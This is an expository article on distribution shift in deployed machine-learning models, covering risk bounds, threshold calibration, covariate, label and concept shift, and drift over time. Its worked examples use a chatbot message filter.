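# Distribution shift in data streams and why future risk becomes unpredictable

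## Risk, data streams and the guarantee that a fixed distribution allows

Distribution shift occurs when the population of cases a machine learning model handles differs from the data its developers used to build and test it. Developers fit a model to past examples, then check how often it errs on other past examples from the same source. Once deployed, the model receives cases one after another, in a data stream, and these may not resemble the old ones. For example, hospitals buy new scanners and spammers change their wording. The model can also cause the change itself. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, repeat an argument by Wouter van Amsterdam and co-authors that an effective model should change the world it acts on, in which case shift is a sign that the system works.

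Distribution shift matters for safety because most statistical guarantees about a model date from before deployment. How useful such a guarantee remains afterwards depends on exactly what it covers and on where the argument for it relies on assumptions about the future.

### Loss, risk and calibration data

Consider a filter that screens messages before they reach a chatbot and allows or blocks each one. The message is the input x, also called the covariates, which is all the information the model has about a case before it makes a prediction. The label y is the true answer the model is meant to predict, here whether the message is harmful. A classifier inside the filter gives each message a score between 0 and 1, and the filter blocks the message if the score reaches a threshold.

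A loss function assigns a number to each decision once the label is known. The simplest choice is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. A developer who fears missed attacks more than needless blocks could assign 1 to a missed attack and 0.2 to a blocked harmless message. The loss can take any form as long as it stays between fixed limits, by convention 0 and 1. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, require these limits because, if losses can grow without limit, the average over a sample may be arbitrarily far from the true average unless one makes further assumptions about the data. For example, a single case too rare to appear in the sample could have a loss large enough to outweigh all the others.

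*A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) defines risk as expected loss, which is the average loss over every combination of input and label that could occur, weighted by probability. If the loss is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, risk is the probability that the model gets the next case wrong. Risk depends on both the model and the distribution, so the same filter has a different risk on messages from schoolchildren than on messages from professional hackers.

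Nobody can observe a risk directly, so developers estimate it from labelled cases. They usually assume that these cases are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, like balls drawn from an urn and put back each time. The distribution that supplied the developers' data is called the source distribution, P_0. A model tends to do better on its own training examples than on new ones, so developers must estimate the risk on labelled cases held back from training, called the calibration data. The training data may come from anywhere, because the guarantee in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) needs only the calibration data and the later test data to share a distribution.

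### What 50 errors in 1,000 cases prove

Suppose the developers run the filter on 1,000 calibration cases and count 50 errors. The observed error rate is 5%. The risk under P_0, written R_0, could be higher, since the sample may have been a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality, a result from 1963, limits how lucky a sample is likely to be. For n independent losses between 0 and 1 with the same expected value, the probability that their average falls below the true risk by x or more is at most exp(−2nx²). To get a bound on the risk, choose a tolerable probability of error δ, set exp(−2nx²) equal to δ and solve for x. With probability at least 1 − δ,

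R_0 ≤ observed average loss + √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) ).

For 95% confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/0.05) is about 3.00. Dividing by 2,000 gives 0.0015, whose square root is about 0.039. The risk is therefore at most about 8.9% (5% + 3.9%).

Halving the margin of 3.9 points takes four times as many cases. With 10,000 cases and the same error rate, the bound would be 6.2%. Hoeffding's inequality also gives a looser bound than necessary. Bates and colleagues present it as an illustration and recommend an exact binomial calculation whenever the loss is only ever 0 or 1. For 50 errors in 1,000 cases, that calculation gives a bound of about 6.3%. Anyone can check Hoeffding's figure by hand, though, and the difference doesn't affect any conclusion about distribution shift.

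The 95% refers to the draw of the calibration data. If many teams each drew 1,000 cases from P_0 and computed a bound, at most one team in twenty would get a bound below the true risk. The 95% is not the probability that the filter is right about a given message, and still less the probability that it will do well next year.

So far the calculation concerns only R_0. The 8.9% applies to tomorrow's messages only if we assume that they also come from P_0, so that the risk on them is R_0. Neither Hoeffding's inequality nor the 1,000 calibration cases, which all date from before deployment, can establish this assumption. Podkopaev and Ramdas state at the start of their paper that performance estimates from held-out data are accurate if the incoming cases are independent draws from the distribution behind the training data.

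The premise can fail even when the calculation is correct. Suppose that the filter errs on 2% of English messages and 32% of messages in other languages, and that 10% of messages under P_0 are not in English. Then R_0 is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32%, which is 5%. If the chatbot later becomes popular abroad and half of its messages arrive in other languages, the risk rises to 17%, nearly twice the bound, although the filter has not changed.

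### Choosing a threshold once

Developers also use calibration data to choose the threshold, so that the risk stays under a chosen limit α. Bates and colleagues do this for models that return a set of possible answers, such as several diagnoses for one scan. Larger sets miss the correct answer less often. They compute an upper bound on the risk for each set size, then choose the smallest size for which that bound and the bounds for all larger sizes are below α. In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) removed the requirement that risk fall steadily as the setting changes, so the approach can be used for nearly any kind of decision threshold. They start from the hypothesis that a candidate threshold is unsafe, with a risk above α, and accept the threshold only if the calibration data refute that hypothesis.

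Suppose α is 10% for the filter. If the true risk were above 10%, the probability of seeing 50 errors or fewer in 1,000 cases would be at most exp(−5), about 0.7%, by Hoeffding's inequality. For a single threshold, that is strong evidence of safety. With 100 candidate thresholds, however, an unsafe one is more likely to look safe by luck. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance, δ, by 100 and so requires a probability below 0.05%. This threshold fails that test using Hoeffding's inequality, though it would pass easily using the exact binomial calculation. Developers can avoid the stricter requirement by testing the candidates in an order fixed beforehand and stopping at the first failure. With either procedure, the probability of accepting any unsafe threshold is at most δ, so developers can choose whichever accepted threshold they prefer.

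The chatbot filter is close to a real use. Messoudi and Mansar (2026), in *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, applied Learn then Test to small, fast models that return a score for decisions such as allowing or blocking a prompt. They defined risk as the share of harmful inputs among those the system allowed, or, for document search, the share of relevant documents among those it discarded. Simpler ways of setting the threshold, such as treating the scores as probabilities, exceeded the target risk in roughly half of the settings that could be evaluated, compared with 7.8% for Learn then Test. However, the calibration and test cases in each of the six datasets came from the same collection, so the premise of a shared distribution held by design.

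Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) relaxed that premise slightly in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They studied language models that answer multiple-choice questions and may decline when unsure. When the mix of question groups differed from that in the calibration data, a single global threshold let individual groups exceed the risk limit in up to 47% of trials.

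Timans and colleagues call this approach static risk control, because its users compute the set of safe thresholds once and then rely on it indefinitely. That is justified if every case in the stream is an independent draw from a fixed distribution P_0, because each threshold's risk is then constant and evidence that it is under the limit stays valid. Timans and colleagues work through this easier case for comparison. As labelled cases come in, the set of thresholds known to be safe can grow but never has to shrink. With probability at least 1 − δ, an accepted threshold's risk is within the limit now and at all future times. The guarantee extends to the future only because P_0 is assumed not to change.

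### The stream, step by step

Without that assumption, one has to keep track of time. Timans and colleagues break each time step t into four events: an input x_t arrives, the model outputs a decision, the true label y_t is revealed, and the system records the loss. The case (x_t, y_t) comes from P_t, the distribution at time t, which may differ from P_0 and from the distribution one step earlier. They place no conditions on the difference. It may be in the inputs, the labels or the relation between them, and it may arise overnight or over years.

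Because the decision comes before the label in the four-event order, no method can prevent a change that begins at time t from affecting at least one decision before anybody has a label that could reveal it. *StreamLTT* (Xu and Lu, 2026) builds this order into its definition of risk, which is the expected loss of a decision given everything known just before the outcome appears. The definition also covers streams in which cases depend on earlier ones, as when an attacker rewords a message that the filter has just blocked, and it reduces to the ordinary definition when the cases are independent draws from one distribution. The four-event order is a relatively favorable case, since in many systems the labels arrive late, for only a few cases, or never.

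Two notions of risk follow from this set-up. The current risk, R_t, is the model's expected loss on a case from P_t. The running risk at time t is the average of the current risks since deployment:

running risk at time t = (R_1 + R_2 + … + R_t) / t.

Podkopaev and Ramdas introduced the running risk into the monitoring of deployed models, for streams whose distribution drifts, and Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) still monitor it in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*. The current risk R_t and the running risk are both expectations, and neither appears in the system's log. The filter's log holds one 0 or 1 per step, and a single 0 is compatible with almost any value of R_t. The running risk is easier to estimate because it can be approximated by averaging many logged losses. Each loss differs from the current risk at its step by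 an amount that is zero on average, whatever P_t is, so over a long stretch these differences largely cancel and the logged average settles close to the running risk.

A safety engineer nevertheless cares about the current risk, because the next user bears it. Suppose the filter runs for 1,000 steps at a risk of 5%, and the risk then jumps to 40%. After 100 more steps, the running risk is (1,000 × 5% + 100 × 40%) / 1,100, or about 8.2%, which is still below the 8.9% that the developers promised. The running risk passes 10% only 167 steps after the jump. The expected number of wrong decisions over those steps is about 67, compared with about eight at the old risk. The longer the period of low risk before the jump, the longer the running risk stays low. Similarly, a period of high risk keeps the running risk elevated after the problem has been fixed.

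Fang (2026) makes the same point in *Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* about forecasts that give a range of values, noting that one failure barely changes an average over several months but dominates the average of the past week. An average over a recent window therefore reacts faster than the running risk but is based on fewer cases.

The running risk multiplied by t is the expected total loss since deployment, which is what matters to an insurer who pays the same sum for every error. But an operator deciding whether to leave the filter on for another hour needs R_t, and especially the values that follow it.

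If the distribution is fixed, the current risk and the running risk both equal R_0 at every step, and the 1,000 calibration cases bound them at 8.9% for as long as the filter runs. If P_t can change, the calibration data describe only P_0, and the log describes only past distributions. What can we infer at time t from the calibration data and the log about the risk at later times?

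## What changes: the inputs, the labels or the relation between them

Inferring anything about later risk from old data requires assuming that some part of the distribution stays the same. Researchers therefore classify shifts by which part changes and which does not.

### Two ways to split a distribution

A distribution gives a probability P(x, y) to each combination of input and label. This probability splits into two factors in two equivalent ways:

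P(x, y) = P(x) P(y|x) = P(y) P(x|y).

In the first version, P(x) is how common a given message is, and P(y|x) is the probability that the message has the label y. In the second, P(y) is how common a label is, for example the share of harmful messages, and P(x|y) describes what messages with that label look like.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. In label shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. In concept shift, P(y|x) changes, so the same input now has a different correct answer.

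P(x)P(y|x) and P(y)P(x|y) describe the same joint distribution, so a change in one usually affects the other. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) gives the example of a pneumonia epidemic. The disease becomes more common, so P(y) rises, but its symptoms, P(x|y), may stay the same. A patient with a cough is then much more likely to have pneumonia than before, so P(y|x) has changed too. Strictly speaking, most label shifts are therefore also concept shifts, but label shift has its own name because the fixed P(x|y) makes a correction possible.

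Which factors are likely to stay fixed depends partly on cause and effect. According to *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), the first version is convenient for predicting effects from causes and the second for predicting causes from effects. Diagnosis is an example of the second kind of problem because it predicts diseases from the symptoms they cause.

The names vary between authors. Lipton and colleagues mention "sample selection bias" as another name for covariate shift and "target shift" for label shift, while *Explanation Shift* (2022) uses "posterior shift" for concept shift. Authors also differ on what must stay fixed, which is more confusing. In *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023) call any change in P(x) an X shift and any change in P(y|x) a Y|X shift, and the two can occur together. A covariate shift is an X shift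 in which P(y|x) stays fixed.

### One filter, three shifts

Suppose the chatbot filter errs on 2% of easy messages and 20% of hard ones, such as those written in slang or code. Under P_0, 10% of messages are hard, so the risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 20%, or 3.8%. Then the chatbot becomes popular with teenagers, and half of the messages are hard. This is a covariate shift, because only the mix of messages has changed, and it raises the risk to 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20%, or 11%.

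To illustrate label shift, suppose a second company uses the same filter in its own chatbot, where the source distribution is different. The filter misses 20% of harmful messages (the positives) and blocks 5% of harmless ones (the negatives). With 10% of messages harmful, the risk is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 5%, or 6.5%. Attackers then discover the chatbot, and the share of harmful messages rises to half. If the new harmful messages resemble the old ones, the filter still misses 20% of them, and the risk becomes 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%, or 12.5%.

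For concept shift, return to the first chatbot and its risk of 3.8%. The company decides to ban questions about picking locks, which it used to allow. These make up 10% of messages, all of them easy, and the filter allowed 98% of them. Each of those decisions was right and is now wrong. The risk is 0.8 × 2% + 0.1 × 98% + 0.1 × 20%, or 13.4%. Users send the same messages as before and the filter blocks the same ones, so a log without labels would look normal. (Whether anyone can notice such a shift without labels is a question for a later section.)

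In the lock-picking example, harmful messages become more common, so counting the true labels would at least show that something had changed. But the relation between inputs and labels can also change while the distribution of labels stays the same. *Explanation Shift* has an example with two independent inputs that follow the same distribution, and a label that is a weighted sum of the two plus noise. Swapping the two weights leaves the distributions of both the inputs and the labels unchanged. If the weights were 1 and 0, a model trained on the old data would now rely entirely on the input that no longer affects the label.

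### Reweighting old cases after a covariate shift

If the shift is purely a covariate shift, developers can estimate the new risk from old labelled cases. Let r(x) be the model's expected loss on input x. Since neither the model nor P(y|x) has changed, r(x) hasn't either. The new risk is the sum of P_t(x) r(x) over all inputs. Multiplying and dividing each term by P_0(x) gives

R_t = average under P_0 of w(x) × loss, where w(x) = P_t(x) / P_0(x).

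The ratio w(x), called the importance weight, is above 1 for inputs that have become more common and below 1 for those that have become rarer. Lipton and colleagues credit Hidetoshi Shimodaira with proposing in 2000 to use these weights in training so that the refitted model suits the new inputs.

Suppose the first company has 1,000 calibration cases: 900 easy ones with 18 errors and 100 hard ones with 20 errors. After the shift, each easy case has a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and each hard case has a weight of 0.5/0.1, or 5. The weighted errors total 18 × 0.56 + 20 × 5, or about 110, which gives the correct risk of 11%. To calculate this, the company needs to know what share of the new messages are hard, but not which ones are harmful.

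Real inputs rarely fall into just two kinds, so developers have to estimate the weights, for example by training a second classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. If its training data contains equal numbers of each and it gives an input a probability p of being new, the estimated weight is p/(1 − p). Lipton and colleagues object that no theory guarantees correct weights when the classifier is a logistic regression.

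Even with correct weights, the estimate can depend heavily on a few cases. In the example, 100 of the 110 weighted errors come from 20 actual errors on hard messages. If only one calibration case in 1,000 had been hard, that case would have had a weight of 500, and the estimate would have depended almost entirely on whether the filter got it right. If P_0 gives a new input no probability, computing its weight would require dividing by zero, and no reweighting of the old cases can represent it.

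Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated a shift that changes the inputs but not the rule that assigns the labels. Half of the points lie near the center of a circle and have label 0, and the other half lie near the circle and have label 1. In the source data, the outer points occupy only a third of the circle, on the right-hand side, so a model that draws a straight line between the two groups is very accurate. After the shift, the outer points are all around the circle, so most of them are on the wrong side of the line, and the model gets about a third of all points wrong. Reweighting the source data would not have predicted this error, because they contain practically no points on the left of the circle.

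Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that concept shift is not well defined without overlap. If P_0 never produces an input x, P_0(y|x) has no definite value there, so nobody can say whether it has changed. They propose matching old inputs with new ones so that the total distance between them is as small as possible, with a small adjustment that makes the matching unique. They measure covariate shift by this total distance, and concept shift by the average difference between the label distributions of matched inputs. This definition works without overlap, but it compares labels at different inputs, so some of the measured concept shift may only reflect the distance between those inputs. It also requires labelled cases from the new distribution, which importance weighting does not.

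### Counting predictions after a label shift

In Lipton and colleagues' pneumonia example, a hospital trains a model in August on X-rays from the previous year, when 0.1% of patients had pneumonia. In January, the model predicts pneumonia for 5% of patients. The true rate may not be 5%, because the model makes mistakes. The rate may well be higher, since a model trained when the disease was rare should tend to classify ambiguous X-rays as negative.

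To find the true rate, Lipton and colleagues assume that the shift is purely a label shift. The model's prediction depends only on x, and P(x|y) is the same as before, so the model still detects the same share of sick patients and still raises a false alarm for the same share of healthy ones. The developers know both shares from the old labelled data. In the second company's chatbot, the filter blocks 80% of harmful messages and 5% of harmless ones. If π is the share of messages that are harmful, then

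share of messages blocked = 0.80 π + 0.05 (1 − π).

The filter blocked 12.5% of messages before the attackers came and now blocks 42.5%. Solving for π gives (0.425 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 50%, which is correct. The company can now calculate the new risk, 12.5%, without labelling any new messages.

With more than two classes, there is one such equation for each class the model can predict. The coefficients come from the confusion matrix, a table of how often the model predicts each class for cases of each true class. Solving the equations gives the new frequency of every class, and dividing each new frequency by the old one gives importance weights for retraining the model. The model doesn't have to be accurate or even unbiased. Lipton and colleagues found after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator in 1966.

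Besides assuming a pure label shift, the method requires that the old data include every class that occurs now and that the confusion matrix be invertible, so that the equations have exactly one solution. A filter that blocked harmful and harmless messages at the same rate would fail the last condition, because its block rate would be the same whatever the value of π. The closer the two rates are, the more a measurement error changes the estimate. With rates of 80% and 5%, an error of one percentage point in the measured share of blocked messages changes the estimate of π by 1.3 points. With rates of 30% and 25%, the same error changes it by 20 points. Lipton and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks with more labelled old cases and more unlabelled new ones, and grows as the matrix approaches one that has no inverse.

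The assumption of a pure label shift matters more than any of this. Suppose that 10% of messages are still harmful, but a news story leads many harmless users to quote a dangerous phrase, and the filter now blocks 38.3% of harmless messages. The total share blocked is again 42.5%, so the company cannot use the block rate alone to distinguish this situation from a label shift. If it assumes a pure label shift, it will conclude that half of its messages are harmful and that the risk is 12.5%, when the risk is actually 36.5%.

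The company could check the label shift assumption by looking at the messages. Lipton and colleagues suggest reweighting the old inputs to match the estimated class frequencies and comparing them with the new inputs. A clear difference means that the assumption is false. In their experiments, on handwritten digits and small photographs, they produced the shifts by changing how many images of each class they sampled, so the assumption was true by design. The good results show that the method works under a pure label shift, not that such shifts are common.

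### Harmful and benign shifts

Podkopaev and Ramdas argue that the decision to raise an alarm should depend more on whether a shift is harmful than on whether it is a covariate or a label shift. A shift is harmful if it raises the risk by more than a tolerance chosen in advance, and benign otherwise. An alarm over a benign shift causes delays and makes the model more expensive to run.

Some researchers argue that pure shifts may be rare and that the assumption behind them cannot be verified. In medical diagnosis, P(y) is the prevalence of each disease and P(x|y) describes its symptoms. Prevalence changes during a flu season, but symptoms can change too, because viruses mutate and vaccines may be only partly effective. If both change together, the shift is neither a covariate shift nor a label shift.

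They also argue that a pure shift may do no harm. In one simulation of a benign covariate shift, the points first spread evenly over a square and then cluster toward one corner, but the boundary between the two classes doesn't move. A model that has learned the boundary well can therefore classify the new points too. In a simulation of label shift, the share of class 1 falls from 70% to 30%. The two classes form clouds of points that are far apart, so the error rate of the best model for the source distribution rises only from about 2% to about 3%.

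When the clouds are closer together, the same kind of shift can be harmful. With 25% of points in class 1, the best model has an error rate of about 13%. If class 1 grows to 75%, its error rate doubles to 26%, but if class 1 shrinks to 10%, it falls to about 9%. If the operator tolerates an increase of five percentage points, the shift becomes harmful once class 1 exceeds about 44%. An operator who knows only that a label shift has occurred therefore can't tell whether the risk has gone up or down.

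Podkopaev and Ramdas found similar differences with real images. They trained a network on clean handwritten digits and tested it on distorted ones, with a tolerance of ten points. The distortions included blurring the image and drawing a zigzag over it, but only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although a person would arguably find it the mildest. In another experiment, a model that returned sets of possible answers for photographs handled light fog but not the densest fog. All these distortions changed the inputs but not the correct answers, so classifying them by type would not have separated the harmful ones from the harmless ones.

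Their argument applies to alarms, but not to repair. Cai and colleagues stress that different shifts need different remedies. Old data may be enough to fix a model after a covariate shift, but may be useless after a concept shift. Focusing on harm also has a practical drawback. Podkopaev and Ramdas do not assume a particular type of shift, so they need labels for at least some new cases to find out whether the risk has risen. The two corrections above need no new labels, but only because they make strong assumptions.

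### Which part moves in real data

To find out which part of the distribution is to blame for a rise in risk, Cai and colleagues developed a method that divides the rise between X shift and Y|X shift. The difficulty is that one can compare P(y|x) before and after only for inputs that occur in both datasets. They therefore construct a shared distribution, which gives an input with old density p and new density q a weight proportional to pq/(p + q). This is large only if the input is common in both. They then go from the old distribution to the new one in three steps:

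1. Change the inputs from the old distribution to the shared one, and keep the old P(y|x).
2. Replace the old P(y|x) with the new one, and keep the shared inputs.
3. Change the inputs from the shared distribution to the new one, and keep the new P(y|x).

The second step measures the effect of Y|X shift, and the other two measure the effect of X shift.

Suppose the share of hard messages in the first chatbot grows from 10% to 50%, and a new policy raises the filter's error rate on hard messages from 20% to 30%. The risk rises from 3.8% to 16%. In the shared distribution, about 21% of messages are hard, and the three steps take the risk from 3.8% to 5.7%, then to 7.8%, and finally to 16%. The method attributes the second step, 2.1 of the 12.2 points or 17%, to Y|X shift. Changing all the inputs first and the policy afterwards would attribute 5 points, or 41%, to it. The percentages depend on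 how the increase is divided, although Cai and colleagues report that other reasonable definitions of the shared distribution led them to much the same conclusions.

Different causes of a drop in accuracy suggest different remedies. Cai and colleagues consider a model that predicts from census data whether people have a job. Its accuracy is 70% in West Virginia, where its training data come from, and 61% in Maryland. If most of the drop occurs because Maryland has more people of the kinds that the model already found difficult, developers can reweight the West Virginia data. If it occurs because similar people have different chances of having a job in the two states, developers need new labels from Maryland or more information about each person. If it comes from groups that were rare in West Virginia, developers should survey those groups.

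Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, used this method on five tabular datasets about people, taxi rides and road accidents. They tested 22 learning algorithms in more than 86,000 configurations, mostly training on data from one place and testing on data from another. In 169 pairs of source and target, accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Y|X shift accounted for more than half of the drop in 87.2% of these pairs, and for more than 60% of it in 70.2%. The following table shows the seven pairs they examined most closely. The last column measures how well models' accuracy on the source data predicts their accuracy on the target data, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship.

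| What the model predicts | Source and target | Drop in accuracy (points) | Share due to Y-given-X shift | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Whether a person has moved house | Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi ride of 30 minutes or more | New York City to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
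| Severe road accident | California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
| Public health insurance | New York, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income above $50,000 | Mostly young to mostly older Californians | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues created the last shift artificially, by choosing how many people of each age to include, to get an example dominated by X shift. In that case and in the comparison of 2010 with 2017, models that did better on the old data generally did better on the new data. Where Y|X shift dominated, doing best on the old data was much weaker evidence that a model would do best on the new data. Algorithms designed to be robust to distribution shift did not reliably help.

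Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause most of these Y|X shifts. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare* (2024) contains a proof of how this can happen. Suppose a variable V influences both the inputs and the label, and only the distribution of V changes. The probability of each label stays the same for people with the same x and the same V. For a model that does not see V, however, both P(y|x) and P(y) generally change. In an invented example, 70% of managers who speak fluent English earn more than $50,000, compared with 30% of other managers. Where 90% of managers are fluent, 66% of all managers earn that much. Where only 20% are fluent, 38% do. A model that knows a person's occupation but not whether they speak fluent English should answer "yes" for managers in the first place and "no" for managers in the second.

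Something like this seems to have happened between California and Puerto Rico. Liu and colleagues looked for the people for whom P(y|x) differed most, and found that many were graduates in business, management and education. They guessed that language mattered in these jobs and added English proficiency to the inputs. The drop in accuracy shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1. Adding it did not significantly help a model trained on data from California and used in South Dakota, so a developer has to know where a model will be used to know which variable is missing.

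These results may not apply to images or text. People usually label an image by looking at it, so the image contains nearly everything that determines the label, and Liu and colleagues expect strong Y|X shifts to be less likely with images unless the labels are very unreliable. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) makes the same distinction between images and tables. It extends the tests of tabular models to 7,650 shifts between places, in three census datasets, and uses language models to add background information that might make up for missing variables. A chatbot filter resembles an image classifier if raters judge each message by its text alone. It is more like the tabular models if the right decision depends on who is asking and why, because the filter doesn't have that information.

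The 87.2% figure covers only pairs in which accuracy fell sharply, so it is weak evidence of how often P(y|x) changes without lowering accuracy much. It also does not separate concept shift from label shift, because a change in P(y) usually changes P(y|x) too, and the method counts at least part of that effect as Y|X shift. Cai and colleagues note that their method can be adapted to label shift by using y in place of x, but the 87.2% comes from the version that uses x. Most importantly for data streams, nearly all the comparisons are between places. In the table's one comparison over time, only 13% of the drop is attributed to Y|X shift, and Liu and colleagues report that X shift was prominent only in their comparisons over time. A model used in one place may therefore face a different mix of shifts from one moved to a new state.

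## How change unfolds in time: jumps, gradual drift and recurrence

The data a model receives in one place over time come from a sequence of distributions, P_0, P_1, P_2 and so on, whereas a comparison between two places involves only two. The pattern of change across the sequence affects how soon anyone notices a rise in risk and whether they could have expected it.

Researchers who study data streams call any change along this path "concept drift". In *Learning under Concept Drift*, Žliobaitė (2010) traces the term to a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger. In this literature, a "concept" is usually the whole joint distribution of inputs and labels, so concept drift includes covariate shift and label shift as well as concept shift.

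### The shapes a path can take

Let A and B be two distributions, such as the messages that a chatbot filter receives before and after some change. In a jump, B replaces A at a single step s:

P_t = A for t < s, and P_t = B for t ≥ s.

The ban on lock-picking questions was a jump, because decisions that were right on one day were wrong on the next. A stepwise change is a series of jumps, with each distribution staying in force for a while:

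P_t = A_k for s_k ≤ t < s_(k+1).

A chatbot that opens in one new country each month would produce this pattern.

Gradual drift spreads the change over many steps. It can happen by mixing, when each case comes from either A or B and the share from B grows:

P_t = (1 − f_t) A + f_t B, where f_t rises from 0 to 1.

Suppose a new version of the chatbot's app lets users dictate their messages. Users install it at different times, so f_t is the share of messages from the new version. Žliobaitė points out that the first few cases from B are easy to mistake for noise.

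Gradual drift can also be incremental, which means that the stream passes through distributions that lie between A and B. A thermometer that reads c degrees too high after one day, 2c after two days and so on is an example:

P_t = P_0 with every reading raised by ct.

Incremental drift differs most clearly from mixing halfway through the change. If typical readings drift incrementally from 20 to 30 degrees, they are near 25 at that point. An equal mixture of the old and new readings has the same average, but hardly any of its readings are near 25.

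In recurrence, an earlier distribution returns after a different one has been in force:

P_t = P_u for some earlier step u, with at least one different distribution in between.

If the whole pattern repeats every m steps, so that P_(t+m) = P_t at every t, the drift is cyclical. For instance, teenagers might send half of a chatbot's messages during every school holiday. Recurrence can also be irregular. Ice cream sales peak each summer, but Žliobaitė notes that the start of the peak depends on the weather. *Characterizing Concept Drift* (Webb, Hyde and colleagues, 2015) adds the blip, a very short change to another distribution and back, such as in an online shop's sales on the discount day after US Thanksgiving weekend. A system that retrains itself on a blip may do worse once the blip is over.

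The names are not standard. Bayram, Ahmed and Kassler (2022), in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation*, found authors who use "concept shift" for a jump and "stepwise drift" for incremental drift. Examples can also be confusing. Khan and Sadaoui's survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) defines gradual drift as a mixture of old and new data but lists slowly degrading machinery as an example. A machine wears out by passing through every state between new and worn, not by alternating between the two.

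### Measuring the path

Webb and colleagues prefer to describe drift with quantitative measures rather than named categories. Their measures require a distance D between distributions, but they leave open which one to use. A simple option is the total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any one event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same case. If the share of hard messages rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes, the distance is 0.4.

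For the stretch from step t to step u, the measures are:

- magnitude = D(P_t, P_u)
- duration = u − t
- path length = D(P_t, P_(t+1)) + … + D(P_(u−1), P_u)
- average rate = path length / duration

(In continuous time, the path length is the limit of this sum as the intervals shrink.) The following table applies them to three ways the share of hard messages could change.

| Share of hard messages | Magnitude | Duration | Path length | Average rate |
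|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps from 10% to 50% | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Rises evenly from 10% to 50% over 1,000 steps | 0.4 | 1,000 | 0.4 | 0.0004 |
| Rises to 50% over 500 steps, then returns to 10% over 500 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.8 | 0.0008 |

An operator who compared only the start and end of the last path would conclude that nothing had happened. Path length can exceed magnitude even when the path never turns back. If the thermometer's readings vary by less than a degree, readings around 20, 25 and 30 do not overlap with one another. The path from 20 through 25 to 30 therefore has a length of at least 2, although its magnitude cannot exceed 1.

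These quantities measure how far the distribution moves, not how much harm the move does. Webb and colleagues simulated streams in which only the distribution of inputs jumped, and tested models that kept learning from new labels. For most of the models based on decision trees, larger jumps caused more errors at first but fewer in the end. In a longer run with one such model, they compared 1,000 pairs of streams, where one stream in each pair had a large jump and the other had none. A million steps after the jump, the error rate was lower on the stream with the jump in 126 pairs, lower on the stream without it in 75, and equal in the rest. The jump probably helped by making some rare combinations of inputs common enough for the model to learn.

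The main argument for measuring drift is that the usual types are ill defined when drift never stops. Saying that a stream jumped from distribution A to distribution B assumes that A held for some time before the jump and B for some time after it. When Webb and colleagues formally defined the types, they had to add thresholds, which they consider subjective, for how long a distribution must last to count as stable and how quickly a change must happen to count as abrupt. If the distribution changes at every step, there are no stable periods, and nobody can sensibly distinguish a long run of small jumps from continuous drift. Žliobaitė notes that the speed and frequency of a change also depend on the length of time examined. A change that takes a month looks slow to someone who reads the log every hour, but like a jump to someone who compares yearly averages.

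These measures are hard to use in practice because they require knowing the distributions. If only one case arrives per step, the log contains a single draw from each P_t. To estimate P_t, an analyst has to pool neighboring steps and assume their distributions are similar. Webb and colleagues concede that accurate estimates will often be infeasible with real data.

### A jump and a slow climb under the same limit

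How the risk changes over time matters a great deal to an operator who watches the running risk. Suppose again that the filter has run for 1,000 steps at a risk of 5%, with a limit of 10%. If the risk then jumps to 25%, the current risk exceeds the limit at once, but the running risk exceeds it only about 333 steps later.

Now suppose that the risk climbs evenly from 5% to 25% over 1,000 steps. It rises by 0.02 percentage points per step, so the current risk reaches 10% after 250 steps. The average risk over the first k steps of the climb is 5% + 0.01% × k, which makes the running risk

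(1,000 × 5% + k × (5% + 0.01% × k)) / (1,000 + k).

The running risk reaches the 10% limit only when k is 1,000, when the current risk is already 25%. This is 750 steps after the current risk crosses the limit, more than twice the delay after the jump.

Both delays arise because the running risk includes the early steps, when the filter was expected to make fewer errors than the limit allows. Over the first 1,000 steps, a risk of exactly 10% would give 100 expected errors, and this filter was expected to make 50. The running risk stays below 10% until later errors above the limit offset this margin of 50. After the jump, the margin shrinks by 0.15 errors per step, so it lasts 333 steps. In the slow climb, the risk is still below the limit for the first 250 steps, which adds about six errors to the margin, and the margin then shrinks slowly. If the filter had run at 5% for 10,000 steps before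 the jump, the margin would have lasted 3,333 steps after it.

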